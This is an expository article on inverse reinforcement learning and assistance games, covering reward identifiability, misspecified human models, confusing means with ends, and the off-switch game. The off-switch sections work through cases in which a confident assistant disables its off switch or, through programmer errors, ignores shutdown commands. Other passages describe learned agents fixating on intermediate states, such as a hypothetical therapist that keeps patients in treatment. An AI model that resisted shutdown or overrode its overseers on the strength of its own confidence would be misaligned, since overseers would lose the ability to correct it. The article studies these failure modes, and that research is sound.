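Even a learner that never influences its teacher can draw the wrong conclusion from what she does. Suppose the household assistant stops asking questions and only watches its owner tidy up, switch on the radio and throw toys into the toy box, for any number of years. Trying to work out someone's goals from such behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. It starts with a policy and looks for the reward function behind it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a policy that earns a lot of reward.

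How accurately a person's goals must be inferred depends on what the inference is for. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that someone who only wants a machine to copy an expert doesn't need the expert's real goals, as long as the inferred goals help with the copying. Learning what a person values, however, requires identifying their real goals.

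### What unlimited observation leaves open

A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would single it out. Whether it is identifiable depends on the learner's human model. The simplest model assumes that people always choose the best action. Another assumes that people are noisily rational, meaning that they are more likely to choose better actions but sometimes make mistakes, as in the formula with $\beta$ that Jeon and colleagues used. For each model, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which changes to a reward function would leave the data the same. A learner can't detect those changes from any amount of such data.

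One such change is potential shaping. Choose any number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, for each state $s$. When action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, the new reward is

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Take a living room with two states, messy and orderly, and let the step weight $\gamma$ be 0.9. The owner's reward $R$ is 1 for every evening that ends with an orderly room. Set the potential at 30 for orderly and 0 for messy:

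| What happens that evening | $R$ | $R'$ |
|---|---|---|
| The messy room becomes orderly | 1 | 28 |
| The orderly room stays orderly | 1 | −2 |
| The orderly room becomes messy | 0 | −30 |
| The messy room stays messy | 0 | 0 |

A person with reward $R$, who likes living in an orderly room, behaves identically to a person with $R'$, who loves the act of tidying, hates making a mess and slightly dislikes the order itself. Starting from a mess, tidying up and keeping the room tidy is worth $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \ldots = 10$ under $R$. Under $R'$, tidying earns 28 and each later evening loses 2, which after discounting also comes to $28 - 18 = 10$. Leaving the mess alone is worth 0 under both. From an orderly room, every policy scores exactly 30 less under $R'$ than under $R$, so the ranking of policies is the same. The totals differ only by the potential of the starting state, because the potential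 added on entering a state cancels out on leaving it.

Another undetectable change moves reward between the possible outcomes of one action. Suppose the owner's throws land in the toy box half the time and on the floor the other half. If the box is worth 1 and the floor 0, a throw is worth 0.5 on average. The average is the same if the box is worth −5 and the floor 6. The owner chooses to throw before she knows where the toy will land, so her choices depend only on the average.

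Skalse and colleagues' main results, for a known environment and a known $\beta$, are roughly these:

| Data in unlimited supply | Changes to the reward that leave the data the same |
|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | Any change that keeps the same actions best in every state |
| Noisily rational behaviour | Potential shaping, and moving reward between the outcomes of an action without changing its average |
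| Noisy comparisons of stretches of behaviour of any length | Changes to the reward for impossible events |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories from the start | Potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and changes to the reward for events that can't be reached |
| Error-free comparisons of stretches of any length | At least multiplication by a positive number and changes to the reward for impossible events, and in some environments more |

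Mistakes make the data more informative, because choices that are always correct don't show how much better one option is than the other. If someone picks the better option 73% of the time in one comparison and 99% of the time in another, the difference in value is larger in the second. But Skalse and colleagues caution that this relies on people's errors following the assumed formula exactly, and on the learner seeing every comparison many times.

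### When the remaining ambiguity matters

If every reward function that fits the data makes the same behaviour optimal, the learner doesn't need to identify the right one. An assistant that learned $R'$ would tidy this living room just as well as one that learned $R$. Skalse and Abate conclude that the ambiguity is harmless for all the standard models of behaviour, provided the learner uses the reward in the environment where it was learned.

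Even error-free comparisons can leave open how much a person values each outcome. Suppose the owner prefers an orderly room (worth 1) to a neat pile on the floor, and prefers the pile to a mess (worth 0). From her ranking, the assistant knows only that the pile is worth something between 0 and 1. Now suppose it must choose between making the pile and trying a shortcut that is equally likely to end in order or in a mess. It should take the shortcut only if the pile is worth less than 0.5, which it can't determine from the ranking.

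In a new environment the harmless differences can become serious. Suppose the assistant throws toys with its own arm and hits the box 90% of the time. Under the owner's real reward, its throws are worth 0.9 each. Under the other reward, with −5 for the box and 6 for the floor, they are worth

$$0.9 \times (-5) + 0.1 \times 6 = -3.9$$

so an assistant that had settled on that reward would avoid throwing, or would learn to miss. Skalse and colleagues prove that there is no limit to this. Name any value, good or bad, for each action whose consequences have changed. Some reward function fits all the old behaviour perfectly and gives those actions exactly the values named.

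This strong result applies to rewards that depend on an action's outcome. If the reward could depend only on the state and the action, a throw would be worth 0.5, and there would be no way to shift reward between its outcomes. That removes the ambiguity in the formal model but doesn't help the owner much, because a throw that nearly always hits the box is worth more than 0.5 to her. Potential shaping, by contrast, carries over safely to new environments as long as $\gamma$ stays the same.

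Giving the assistant a longer arm also changes the environment, because it makes possible some of the events on which the order, camera and button goals differ.

### Separating values from mistakes

So far the learner has known how its owner's choices depend on her values. In practice it has to work out both what she wants and how good she is at getting it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether it can. They describe a person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases, forgetfulness and bad habits. The learner sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$, which they generously assume it knows perfectly.

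Even so, the policy $\pi$ is consistent with every reward function. For any $R$, at least one planner produces $\pi$ from it, namely the one that ignores the reward and always outputs $\pi$.

A single choice is enough to show the problem. On 73% of evenings the owner switches the radio on (A), and on the rest she leaves the room quiet (B). If $\Delta$ is the value of A minus the value of B, the noisily rational model gives

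$$P(\text{A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\Delta}}$$

Only the product $\beta\Delta$ matters, and it has to be about 1:

| Value gap $\Delta$ | Rationality $\beta$ | Probability of A | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73% | She clearly prefers the radio but is careless |
| 0.1 | 10 | 73% | She barely prefers the radio but chooses carefully |
| −1 | −1 | 73% | She prefers quiet but tends to do the opposite of what she wants |

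Observing more evenings would give a more precise estimate of the product, but would never determine the two factors separately. Negative rationality is a crude description of a smoker who wants to stop, or of someone who switches the radio on out of habit and then wishes she hadn't.

Confusing the first case with the second does no harm if the owner lives alone and is equally careful about everything, because dividing all her value gaps by ten does not change how her options rank. The confusion matters if the assistant must weigh her wishes against someone else's. If her husband prefers quiet by 0.5, the radio has the higher total value in the first case, and quiet has the higher total in the second. In the third case, quiet is the better choice whether or not anyone else is there.

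Watching her in more environments may not help, unlike with the throws. A planner covers her behaviour in every situation, so a learner that can choose any planner can explain anything new she does.

The natural response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by description length and found three very simple explanations that are useless:

- She wants nothing, and her planner outputs her policy regardless.
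- Whatever she does is exactly what she wants, and she never makes a mistake.
- Whatever she does is exactly what she doesn't want, and she always chooses the worst option.

They argue that no sensible explanation can be much simpler than the three useless ones. Given any planner and reward that fit her behaviour, a short program can compute her policy by applying the planner to the reward. The pair therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. Each useless explanation consists of that description and a few extra bits, so all three are close to the minimum. If her policy takes 5,000 bits to describe, for example, they might take 5,020.

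Simplicity also fails to separate a sensible explanation from its opposite. Suppose $p$ and $R$ describe her correctly. Define a new planner $-p$ that does with any reward what $p$ would do with the negative of that reward. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

so a person with the opposite values and the opposite planner behaves in exactly the same way. Writing two minus signs takes only a few bits. A few bits can still count for something, since a four-bit difference gives prior odds of 16 to 1. But nothing in the theorem guarantees that the correct pair is the shorter of the two, and no amount of observation would improve the odds.

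All this assumes a reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language in which the right answer has a one-symbol name, but they would need to know the answer first.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible explanation is much more complex than the useless ones, though they call this a conjecture. A sensible explanation has to include how far each bias affects each choice. For example, in one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes. In a 1974 study of a well-known puzzle about gambles, participants disagreed about what was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An account of the owner's irrationality would therefore depend partly on who wrote it. This evidence makes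 the conjecture plausible, but the problem doesn't depend on it, because the opposite values would remain an alternative explanation even if the right one were short.

Yet people constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that they did not get them from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and link the point to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise. Their result does not rule out that a machine with a few such assumptions could learn the rest from data.

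### When a wrong human model gives a wrong reward

Any human model simple enough to use will be wrong in places, so it matters which errors are safe. Skalse and Abate write $f$ for the model that the learner assumes and $g$ for the way people really behave. If the person's true reward is $R^*$, the learner sees the behaviour $g(R^*)$ and looks for a reward $\hat R$ that would produce it under the assumed model:

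$$f(\hat R) = g(R^*)$$

The error is safe if every $\hat R$ satisfying this equation is equivalent to $R^*$ for the purpose at hand, and if real people never do anything that the assumed model $f$ rules out. The learner infers the wrong reward when the behaviour it sees would also result, under the wrong model, from a reward that differs from the true one in some important way. Skalse and Abate add that even a correct $f$ must leave little enough ambiguity about the reward to be usable.

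Some errors pass this test. If the learner assumes $\beta = 1$ and the owner's real $\beta$ is 2, it will infer value gaps twice as large as the real ones but still identify the same actions as best. If her real $\beta$ is −1, it will rank her options in reverse. A model in which people never make mistakes also fails, because it gives zero probability to the first mistake, and what the learner does after seeing one depends on the details of its program.

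People's false beliefs can also lead to wrong conclusions about what they value. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) describes a man, Ben, who takes a can of anchovies off a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. A model in which people always know what they are choosing would represent him as wanting anchovies in both cases.

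Skalse and Abate found that even a mild error about $\gamma$ can lead to a very large error in the reward. In the two-state living room, suppose each evening counts 0.95 as much to the owner as the one before, but the assistant assumes 0.9. Under that assumption, her tidying fits $R$ and $R'$ equally well, so the assistant may settle on $R'$. As long as it plans with 0.9, its errors about the weight and the reward cancel out, and nobody notices either. If someone later corrects the weight without teaching it the reward again, it will stop tidying, because at the correct weight tidying and staying tidy is worth $28 - 2 \times 19 = -10$ under $R'$, and leaving the mess is worth 0.

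Most methods assume that the weight people give to future rewards falls by the same factor at every step, but Skalse and Abate cite a large body of behavioural research in which people discount the near future more steeply than the distant future. They also found that reward inference is highly sensitive to errors about how actions lead to outcomes. However, they describe a study by Chan and others in which better models of human behaviour reduced the errors in the inferred rewards.

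### Mistaking means for ends

People's choices reflect what they expect to happen later as well as what they like now. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. Her assistant should cook vegetables more often if she likes the taste, but look for healthier ice cream if she dislikes the taste and is thinking of her health.

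Marklund and colleagues show that confusing the two can produce the worst possible behaviour, even though it might seem a small mistake because an assistant that values the same steps as a person ought to take those steps. Their example has three states, which might look like this in a household. An ordinary day is worth 0. Each day there is a 1% chance of finding a date when all the owner's friends can come to a party. The assistant then has to stack the furniture against the wall, and that day is worth −1. The party is the next day and is worth 100, after which ordinary days resume. The assistant could instead leave the furniture stacked and keep postponing the party.

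If $M$ is the value of the party and $\epsilon$ the daily chance of a date, the best policy earns an average per day of

$$\frac{\epsilon(M-1)}{1+2\epsilon} = \frac{0.01 \times 99}{1.02} \approx 0.97$$

according to the formula in the appendix of Marklund and colleagues. Leaving the furniture stacked forever earns −1 a day, and no policy does worse.

Now suppose the assistant's reward function mixes how good each state is with how promising it is. Marklund and colleagues define the mixture, up to a change of scale or an added constant, as

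$$\hat r = (1-\lambda)\,r + \lambda V$$

Here $r$ is the true reward, $V$ is the value of a state including everything it leads to, and $\lambda$ is the degree of confusion. Relative to an ordinary day, $V$ is about 97 for stacked furniture, because a party is about to follow, and 99 for the party. With $\lambda$ at 3%, stacked furniture gets a reward of about 1.94 instead of −1. Leaving it stacked scores 1.94 a day, while holding parties averages 1.00, so the assistant never holds one. In this household, the assistant stops holding parties once $\lambda$ reaches just over 2%. More generally, Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of confusion, however small, leads to the worst policy if the final goal is valuable enough and the chances to reach it are rare enough.

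Potential shaping also rewards progress, but it doesn't create this trap. With a shaped reward, the agent gets credit for reaching a promising state, loses it on leaving, and earns nothing extra for staying, whereas the mixture gives the credit again every day the agent stays.

A standard learning method can produce the confusion by itself. It shows people pairs of short stretches of behaviour and assumes that they prefer whichever contains more reward. But a person comparing two stretches will also consider where each one ends. Under the model of choice that Marklund and colleagues use, the score of a stretch that visits states $s_0, \ldots, s_T$ is

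$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t) + V(s_T)$$

The method assumes the sum without the last term. If the comparisons are between single steps from the same state and link all the states together, the method provably learns exactly $V$ plus a constant. In the party example, this always produces the worst policy if the party is worth more than about 1.01.

In Skalse and colleagues' results, comparisons between short stretches of behaviour left the least ambiguity, because they determine the reward of everything that can happen. But if the model of the human is slightly wrong, the same kind of data leads just as firmly to the wrong reward, so low ambiguity does not protect against misspecification.

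There is some evidence that trained systems learn to value a step towards a goal as if it were the goal itself. In 2018 Ibarz and others trained game-playing agents on rewards learned from people. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has to climb down a ladder on the way to a key, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder that learns to value short spells without hand-washing, an early step in treatment. A cured patient would leave, so the therapist keeps the patient practising short spells instead of moving on to longer ones.

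They prove the theorem about slight confusion only for the three-state example, and real learned rewards are unlikely to be an exact mixture of $r$ and $V$. But they expect similar trouble wherever the goal is hard to reach repeatedly and some promising but unpleasant state is easy to stay in.

### Stating assumptions about people

If simple explanations don't reveal a person's values, designers can state their assumptions about people and try to make them accurate. For instance, assuming that $\beta$ is positive rules out the possibility that the owner does the opposite of what she wants. That assumption probably holds for most of her choices but not for a few, such as habits she regrets.

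A better assumption can also stop a learner from confusing means with ends. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) describe a method that includes the missing term $V(s_T)$ and learns both $r$ and $V$ from people's choices. In the party example, a learner that knows the 97 for stacked furniture is a forecast can subtract what the owner expects the next day to be worth. This gives −0.97 for an ordinary day, −1.97 for stacked furniture and 99.03 for the party. These are the true rewards of 0, −1 and 100, each lowered by 0.97. The calculation works because the owner's forecasts are right and the learner knows how likely a party is. If she overestimates the chance that her friends are free, the calculation will give the wrong rewards unless the learner also models her optimism.

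De Font-Reaulx wants machines to model beliefs and purposes in general. He gives the value of an outcome $o$ as

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

where $r(o)$ is its value in itself and each impact is the difference the person thinks it will make to some other outcome $x_i$. His example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine. If avoiding flu is worth 10 to her and she believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 30% to 10%, the vaccine is worth 2. A standard method might conclude that she enjoys being vaccinated.

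This also allows a machine to infer some values from other values. De Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, though he has never seen this person near one, because a scorpion threatens things that nearly everyone cares about. He thinks the same reasoning would let a machine predict what people think of catastrophes that have never happened.

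This is a good answer to the objection that people can't demonstrate all their values, but it doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. A person's beliefs are also hidden, so the learner must estimate them as well. Miriam may dread the flu, or she may think the risk is small and want to please her doctor. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what a machine should do for someone who values smoking only because he believes it is safe. Even a perfect model of him would not determine whether the machine should serve the wish he has or the one he would have if he knew the facts.

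Another option is to learn the planner from data as well. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a promising attempt that starts from noisy rationality and adapts to a person's systematic errors. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and others ran into significant practical difficulties when they studied a similar approach.

### More kinds of data and more cautious policies

Different kinds of data can make up for each other's gaps. Skalse and colleagues prove that if each of two sources contains something the other lacks, together they leave strictly less ambiguity than either does alone. They add that most sources have similar gaps within one environment, so it may be more useful to watch the same person in several. In the case of the throws, let $x$ be the value of hitting the box and $y$ the value of hitting the floor. If the owner hits the box half the time, the assistant can learn only that

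$$0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5$$

If she practises until she hits it 90% of the time, and the assistant can tell that her throws are now worth 0.9, it also learns that $0.9x + 0.1y = 0.9$. Only $x = 1$ and $y = 0$ satisfy both equations.

But more data doesn't replace the assumptions about people. If the assistant asks the owner whether she likes the radio, her answer is another piece of behaviour, and the assistant needs a model of how her answers depend on her values. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's assessments of their own values change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

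A learner might instead accept that several reward functions remain and choose a policy that does reasonably well under all of them. Suppose the owner is away for a week and the assistant, which can now reach the wall, still can't tell whether the order goal, the camera goal or the button goal is the right one. If it tidies the room and presses the button every evening, it fully satisfies all three, though pressing the button is unnecessary unless the button goal is the right one.

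This works because the three goals are compatible. If we assume nothing about the owner, every reward function remains possible, including the opposite of each one. Suppose she may want either an orderly room or a messy one. An assistant that tidies on five evenings out of seven loses 2 if she wants order and 5 if she wants a mess. However many evenings it tidies, the two losses add up to 7, so one of them is at least 3.5. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general form of this result, which Tom Everitt and others proved in 2017. For every policy, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half of the most that any policy could lose under any reward function. A cautious policy is therefore useful only after some assumption has ruled out the opposites, and it does not protect against a goal that nobody considered.

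When the remaining candidate values conflict, the learner can try to find out more before it acts. Van Roy uses the story of King Midas, who wishes for everything he touches to turn to gold. He suggests that the genie should have asked whether Midas meant even his food. The genie would still have had to judge whether the king had thought about his answer.

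## Assistance games, in which a machine serves goals it does not know

An assistance game is a cooperative game in which a person and a machine share one reward function that only the person knows. Because the machine's only aim is to serve someone whose goals it doesn't know, it has a reason to ask before it acts and to heed the answer. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed assistance games in response to two flaws in simply inferring a person's reward function and giving it to a robot. First, a robot that sees its owner reach for coffee every morning should learn that she wants coffee, without wanting coffee itself. Second, an owner who makes her coffee efficiently while the robot watches is a poor teacher, since she never shows it where she keeps the spare supplies.

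### How the game works

The game has a set of states $S$, a set of actions for each player, and a reward function $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ that depends on the state, the person's action $a^H$, the robot's action $a^R$ and a parameter $\theta$. The parameter stands for what the person values. At the start, $\theta$ is drawn at random from a set $\Theta$, using a prior that both players know, and only the person sees its value. At each step both players see the state, act, see each other's action and receive the same reward.

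For the household assistant, $\Theta$ might contain the order goal, the camera goal and the button goal. The owner knows that $\theta$ is the order goal, while the assistant starts by assigning each goal a probability of one third. The owner has a reason to teach and the assistant has a reason to learn, without being told to, because doing so raises the reward they share.

Games in which two players hold private information are usually very hard to solve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that this one reduces to a planning problem for a single agent that can't see the whole state, known as a partially observable Markov decision process or POMDP. They imagine a coordinator who sees only what both players see. Before each step the coordinator gives the assistant an action and gives the owner a rule, such as "if you want order, pick up the toys; if you want the button down, press it". The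 owner looks up her own $\theta$ in the rule and acts. Because the coordinator knows the rule, her action is evidence about $\theta$, and the coordinator updates its probabilities with Bayes' rule. The parameter is the only thing the coordinator can't see, so the planning problem has $|S| \times |\Theta|$ states. The best pair of policies therefore doesn't need to depend on the full history, and the assistant can act on the current state and its current belief about $\theta$.

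The number of rules still grows exponentially with the number of goals. With four actions and three possible goals, the coordinator has $4^3 = 64$ rules to choose from at each step, but with 20 goals it has $4^{20}$, more than a trillion. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential factor. The person knows $\theta$ as well as everything the robot knows, so a planner can work out her best action for each goal separately. The method also allows for people who don't always choose the best action.

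Solutions to assistance games can include deliberate teaching. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and a staple $1-\theta$. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.52 and the robot at first considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If she acts as if she were alone, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot infers that $\theta$ is above 0.5, probably well above, and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If she instead makes one of each, her items are worth 1.00, but the robot infers that she values the two kinds equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.04 on her own items and gains 3.2 on the robot's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that acting as an expert would alone is not, in general, the best way to teach, so a learner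 that assumes the person always acts that way may misread a good teacher.

These solutions describe the best that two players could do if they agreed on a plan before the person learned $\theta$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a real system would also have to work with a person who has not agreed to such a plan.

### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed goal usually has a reason to keep itself running. As Stuart Russell has remarked, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. In 2015 Soares and others tried to design a utility function that would let people switch a machine off without otherwise changing what it does. At best, they could make the machine indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked in *The Off-Switch Game* whether making the machine uncertain about its goal would work better.

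Suppose the assistant is considering taking the boxes in the hall to a charity shop. With probability 0.6 the owner has finished with them, and clearing them out is worth +10 to her. With probability 0.4 they hold things she wants to keep, and it is worth −8. She knows which. The assistant can act at once and make sure she can't stop it, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce its plan and leave the off switch within her reach. Acting at once is worth

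$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-8) = 2.8$$

If she always judges correctly, she lets the good plan go ahead and stops the bad one, so deferring to her is worth

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$$

The difference of 3.2 is the expected loss that her veto prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person chooses rationally, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the machine is unsure whether the action is good or bad. This holds for the same reason that free information can't hurt a rational decision-maker, since the person's choice to allow or stop the action shows the machine whether it is good.

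The result depends on her decision being related to the plan's value. The assistant would learn nothing about the boxes from a power cut that stopped half of its plans at random, and leaving itself exposed to one would reduce the expected value from 2.8 to 1.4. So an assistant in this game would guard against power cuts but leave the switch alone.

### Deferring to a person who makes mistakes

Now suppose the owner gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, whichever kind of boxes they are. Deferring is then worth

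$$0.6(1-e) \times 10 + 0.4e \times (-8) = 6 - 9.2e$$

This falls below 2.8 when $e$ exceeds 3.2/9.2, or about 35%. Above that rate, an assistant that wants only to serve her will disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

They model mistakes with the noisily rational formula, in which people err less when more is at stake. At $\beta = 0.1$ the owner would allow the good plan 73% of the time and stop the bad one 69% of the time, so deferring would be worth about 3.4.

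The 35% also depends on how sure the assistant is. If it gives the good case a probability $p$, it gains from deferring only while

$$p < \frac{8(1-e)}{8(1-e) + 10e}$$

| The owner's error rate | The assistant stops deferring once its confidence in the plan exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1% | 98.8% |
| 5% | 93.8% |
| 10% | 87.8% |
| 20% | 76.2% |

An assistant that keeps learning will stop deferring to any fallible owner once it believes it has learned enough. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the limiting case, that a machine certain of a person's reward function defers to her only if she never makes a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a robot that estimates a person's utilities from what she communicates. If she is only boundedly rational, the robot will disable its off switch if it is certain of her utilities.

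If the assistant really has learned what its owner wants, overriding her serves her better because it avoids her mistakes. At 90% confidence and a 10% error rate, acting is worth 8.2 and deferring 8.02, so she gains 0.18 on average when the assistant overrides her, provided the 90% is right. If such plans are in fact good only 60% of the time, acting is worth 2.8 and deferring 5.08, so she loses 2.28. People want an off switch mainly for cases in which the machine's confidence is misplaced, and in these cases an overconfident machine will override it.

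The theorem can't represent such cases because it assumes the machine's belief is correct. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes this assumption explicit by adding a player called Nature, who draws the value of the action from a probability distribution that the human and the machine both know. A real assistant gets its distribution from its programmers and from what it has learned since.

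### When the programmers make a mistake

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) presents scenarios in which errors in the parameterised reward function remove a machine's incentive to follow shutdown commands. CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Incorrigibility is the opposite of corrigibility. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), quoting Soares and others, explains corrigibility as cooperating with what a system's creators regard as a corrective intervention.

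The boxes show how such an error could work. Suppose the programmer considered only two possibilities, that clearing the hall would please the owner a lot (+10, with probability 0.6) or a little (+2, with probability 0.4), and forgot that the boxes might hold something precious. The assistant then estimates that acting is worth 6.8. If it thinks she errs 10% of the time, deferring is worth 6.12. When she runs for the switch, the assistant has to conclude that she is making a mistake, because none of the goals it can represent would give her a reason to stop it. It can be very uncertain about her goals and still disable the switch, because it doesn't consider the possibility that the boxes hold something precious.

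An error in handling evidence can also stop an assistant from deferring to a human. Say the evidence supports the plan by odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, but a bug makes the assistant count it twice. The odds become 16 to 1, or 94%. If the human is wrong 10% of the time, the assistant defers at 80% but not at 94%.

In both cases, the fault that makes the plan harmful also makes the machine ignore the command to stop. Carey therefore wants researchers to consider machines that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions. For instance, obedience could require only that one small verified module works correctly, rather than the whole prior and reward function, and engineers could check a small module much more thoroughly. But Carey also finds difficulties with simple ways of guaranteeing this in a value learner, similar to those Soares and others had found earlier.

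### Does a nearly right learner correct itself?

The online essay *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* argues, more hopefully, that a value learner that starts close enough to full alignment will fix its remaining errors and converge to it, as a marble near the bottom of a bowl rolls to the lowest point. This has three requirements. The system must be willing to change whatever it uses to rank outcomes, even though its present ranking will always count against the change. The changes must aim at what people want, so the system has to care about that already. Repeated changes must also make net progress, which the essay compares to completing a large and difficult research project.

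An assistance game meets the first two requirements. The assistant always aims to serve the owner and revises only its belief about $\theta$, so it has no reason to protect an old ranking. Whether the assistant makes progress depends on which part of it is slightly wrong.

If the error is in the prior, the assistant can correct it quickly. Suppose it initially gives the order goal a probability of only 1%. With $\beta = 2$, seeing the human choose the toy box over the sofa nine times in a row raises that to 62%. But if the programmer left order off the list of possible goals, its probability starts at zero and stays there. And if the assistant's model of the human is wrong, more evidence can strengthen the wrong conclusion.

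Being close to the intended values also does not guarantee a small loss, as with the assistant that stopped holding parties because it slightly confused means with ends. The marble image holds for errors that the assistant can detect using its own model, provided the owner keeps supplying evidence and the assistant does nothing irreversible in the meantime.

### Correction in a single step

Correction can come too late to help even when the true goal is on the list. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot build a shape from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The person may want a wide shape, which needs two more blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. She places the third block and the robot places the fourth.

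A standard goal-inferring robot assumes that she acts as she would if she were building alone. Someone who wants the wide shape has to place her block at the side. Someone who wants the tall shape could start with either block, so she places it at the side half the time. If the robot's initial belief in the wide shape is $b$ and it then sees a block go to the side, its new belief is at most

$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

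With $b = 0.3$ this is 0.46, so the robot still assigns the tall shape a higher probability and puts the last block on top. If she had put her block on top, the robot would have finished the tall shape by putting its own at the side. If the robot initially assigns the wrong shape a probability above two thirds, no move of hers can stop it from building that shape, even if we assume that she is perfectly rational.

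Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this by having the robot assume that the person is teaching it. A teacher who wants the tall shape would put her block on top, because no one building the wide shape would put it there. A block at the side must then mean the wide shape, so the robot is certain of the goal after one move.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning gives the best possible play for the whole game when it is "action-separable". That requires every possible goal to have at least one signal that no other goal shares, and sending that signal must not reduce the person's reward. The proof also assumes that both players know the robot's prior, and it applies in the limit where both are perfectly rational. Under these conditions a computer can find the solution in time proportional to the number of goals multiplied by the number of actions available to each player. They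 leave open what happens when one action is the best signal for several goals.

The improvement also depends on the person actually teaching. If $b = 0.3$ again, and 30% of people want the wide shape and 70% the tall one, the standard robot always builds the tall shape and is right 70% of the time. The robot that expects teaching is right every time with a perfect teacher. But when people act as if they were alone, it misreads half of those who want the tall shape and is right only 65% of the time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that other researchers have raised this worry. They answer that, whether or not the model is accurate, their robot responds more readily to what people do and so gives them more control. That is true for people who know the signals, but those who don't will steer the robot by accident.

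### Learning to play over many rounds

In the games described so far, the players know a good deal about each other from the start. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (July 2026), Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues study a person and an assistant who have to work out a shared code by trial and error. They describe their algorithms as the first that provably learn to play repeated assistance games efficiently.

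In each of $T$ rounds, the person has a preference $\theta$, which may change from round to round. She takes an action, and the assistant responds after seeing the action but not the preference. Both then receive a reward between 0 and 1. For example, a homeowner might put one of three coloured cards on the table each evening, and the assistant then tidies in one of 20 ways, each of which would satisfy some of her possible wishes. A scheme specifies which card she uses for each wish and how the assistant responds to each card.

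The theorem compares what they earn with what the best fixed scheme would have earned. The assistance regret is

$$R_T^\alpha = \alpha \max_{\pi_H, \pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H, \pi_A; \theta^{(t)}) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H^{(t)}, \pi_A^{(t)}; \theta^{(t)})$$

where $\alpha$ is the fraction of the best result that the players aim for. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues achieve $\alpha = 1 - 1/e$, about 0.63. If the best scheme would have satisfied the owner on 900 evenings out of every 1,000, the guarantee in the long run is about 569.

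The fraction comes from diminishing returns. If the cards serve only as signals, choosing a scheme means picking three ways of tidying that together satisfy as many wishes as possible. A new way adds less when the others already satisfy many of the same wishes. If someone picks $k$ ways one at a time, always adding the most useful, each pick closes at least $1/k$ of the remaining gap between the number of wishes satisfied so far and the number the best $k$ ways would satisfy together. After $k$ picks, the gap is at most $(1-1/k)^k$ of its original size, which is less than $1/e$. The paper's method also covers actions that are useful in themselves. It optimises fractional choices, which is easier, and then rounds them to whole ones.

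The same example shows why nobody is likely to do much better. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that when picking $k$ sets to cover as many items as possible, guaranteeing more than $1-1/e$ of the best coverage is NP-hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues turn any such problem into an assistance game. They conclude that, for any $\alpha$ above $1-1/e$, no algorithm that runs in polynomial time per round can keep the regret polynomial in the size of the game and growing more slowly than $T$ by some fixed power. The exception is if RP = NP, meaning that fast randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP, which few computer scientists believe. The result concerns the hardest large games. With three cards and 20 responses, a computer could try all 8,000 ways of responding.

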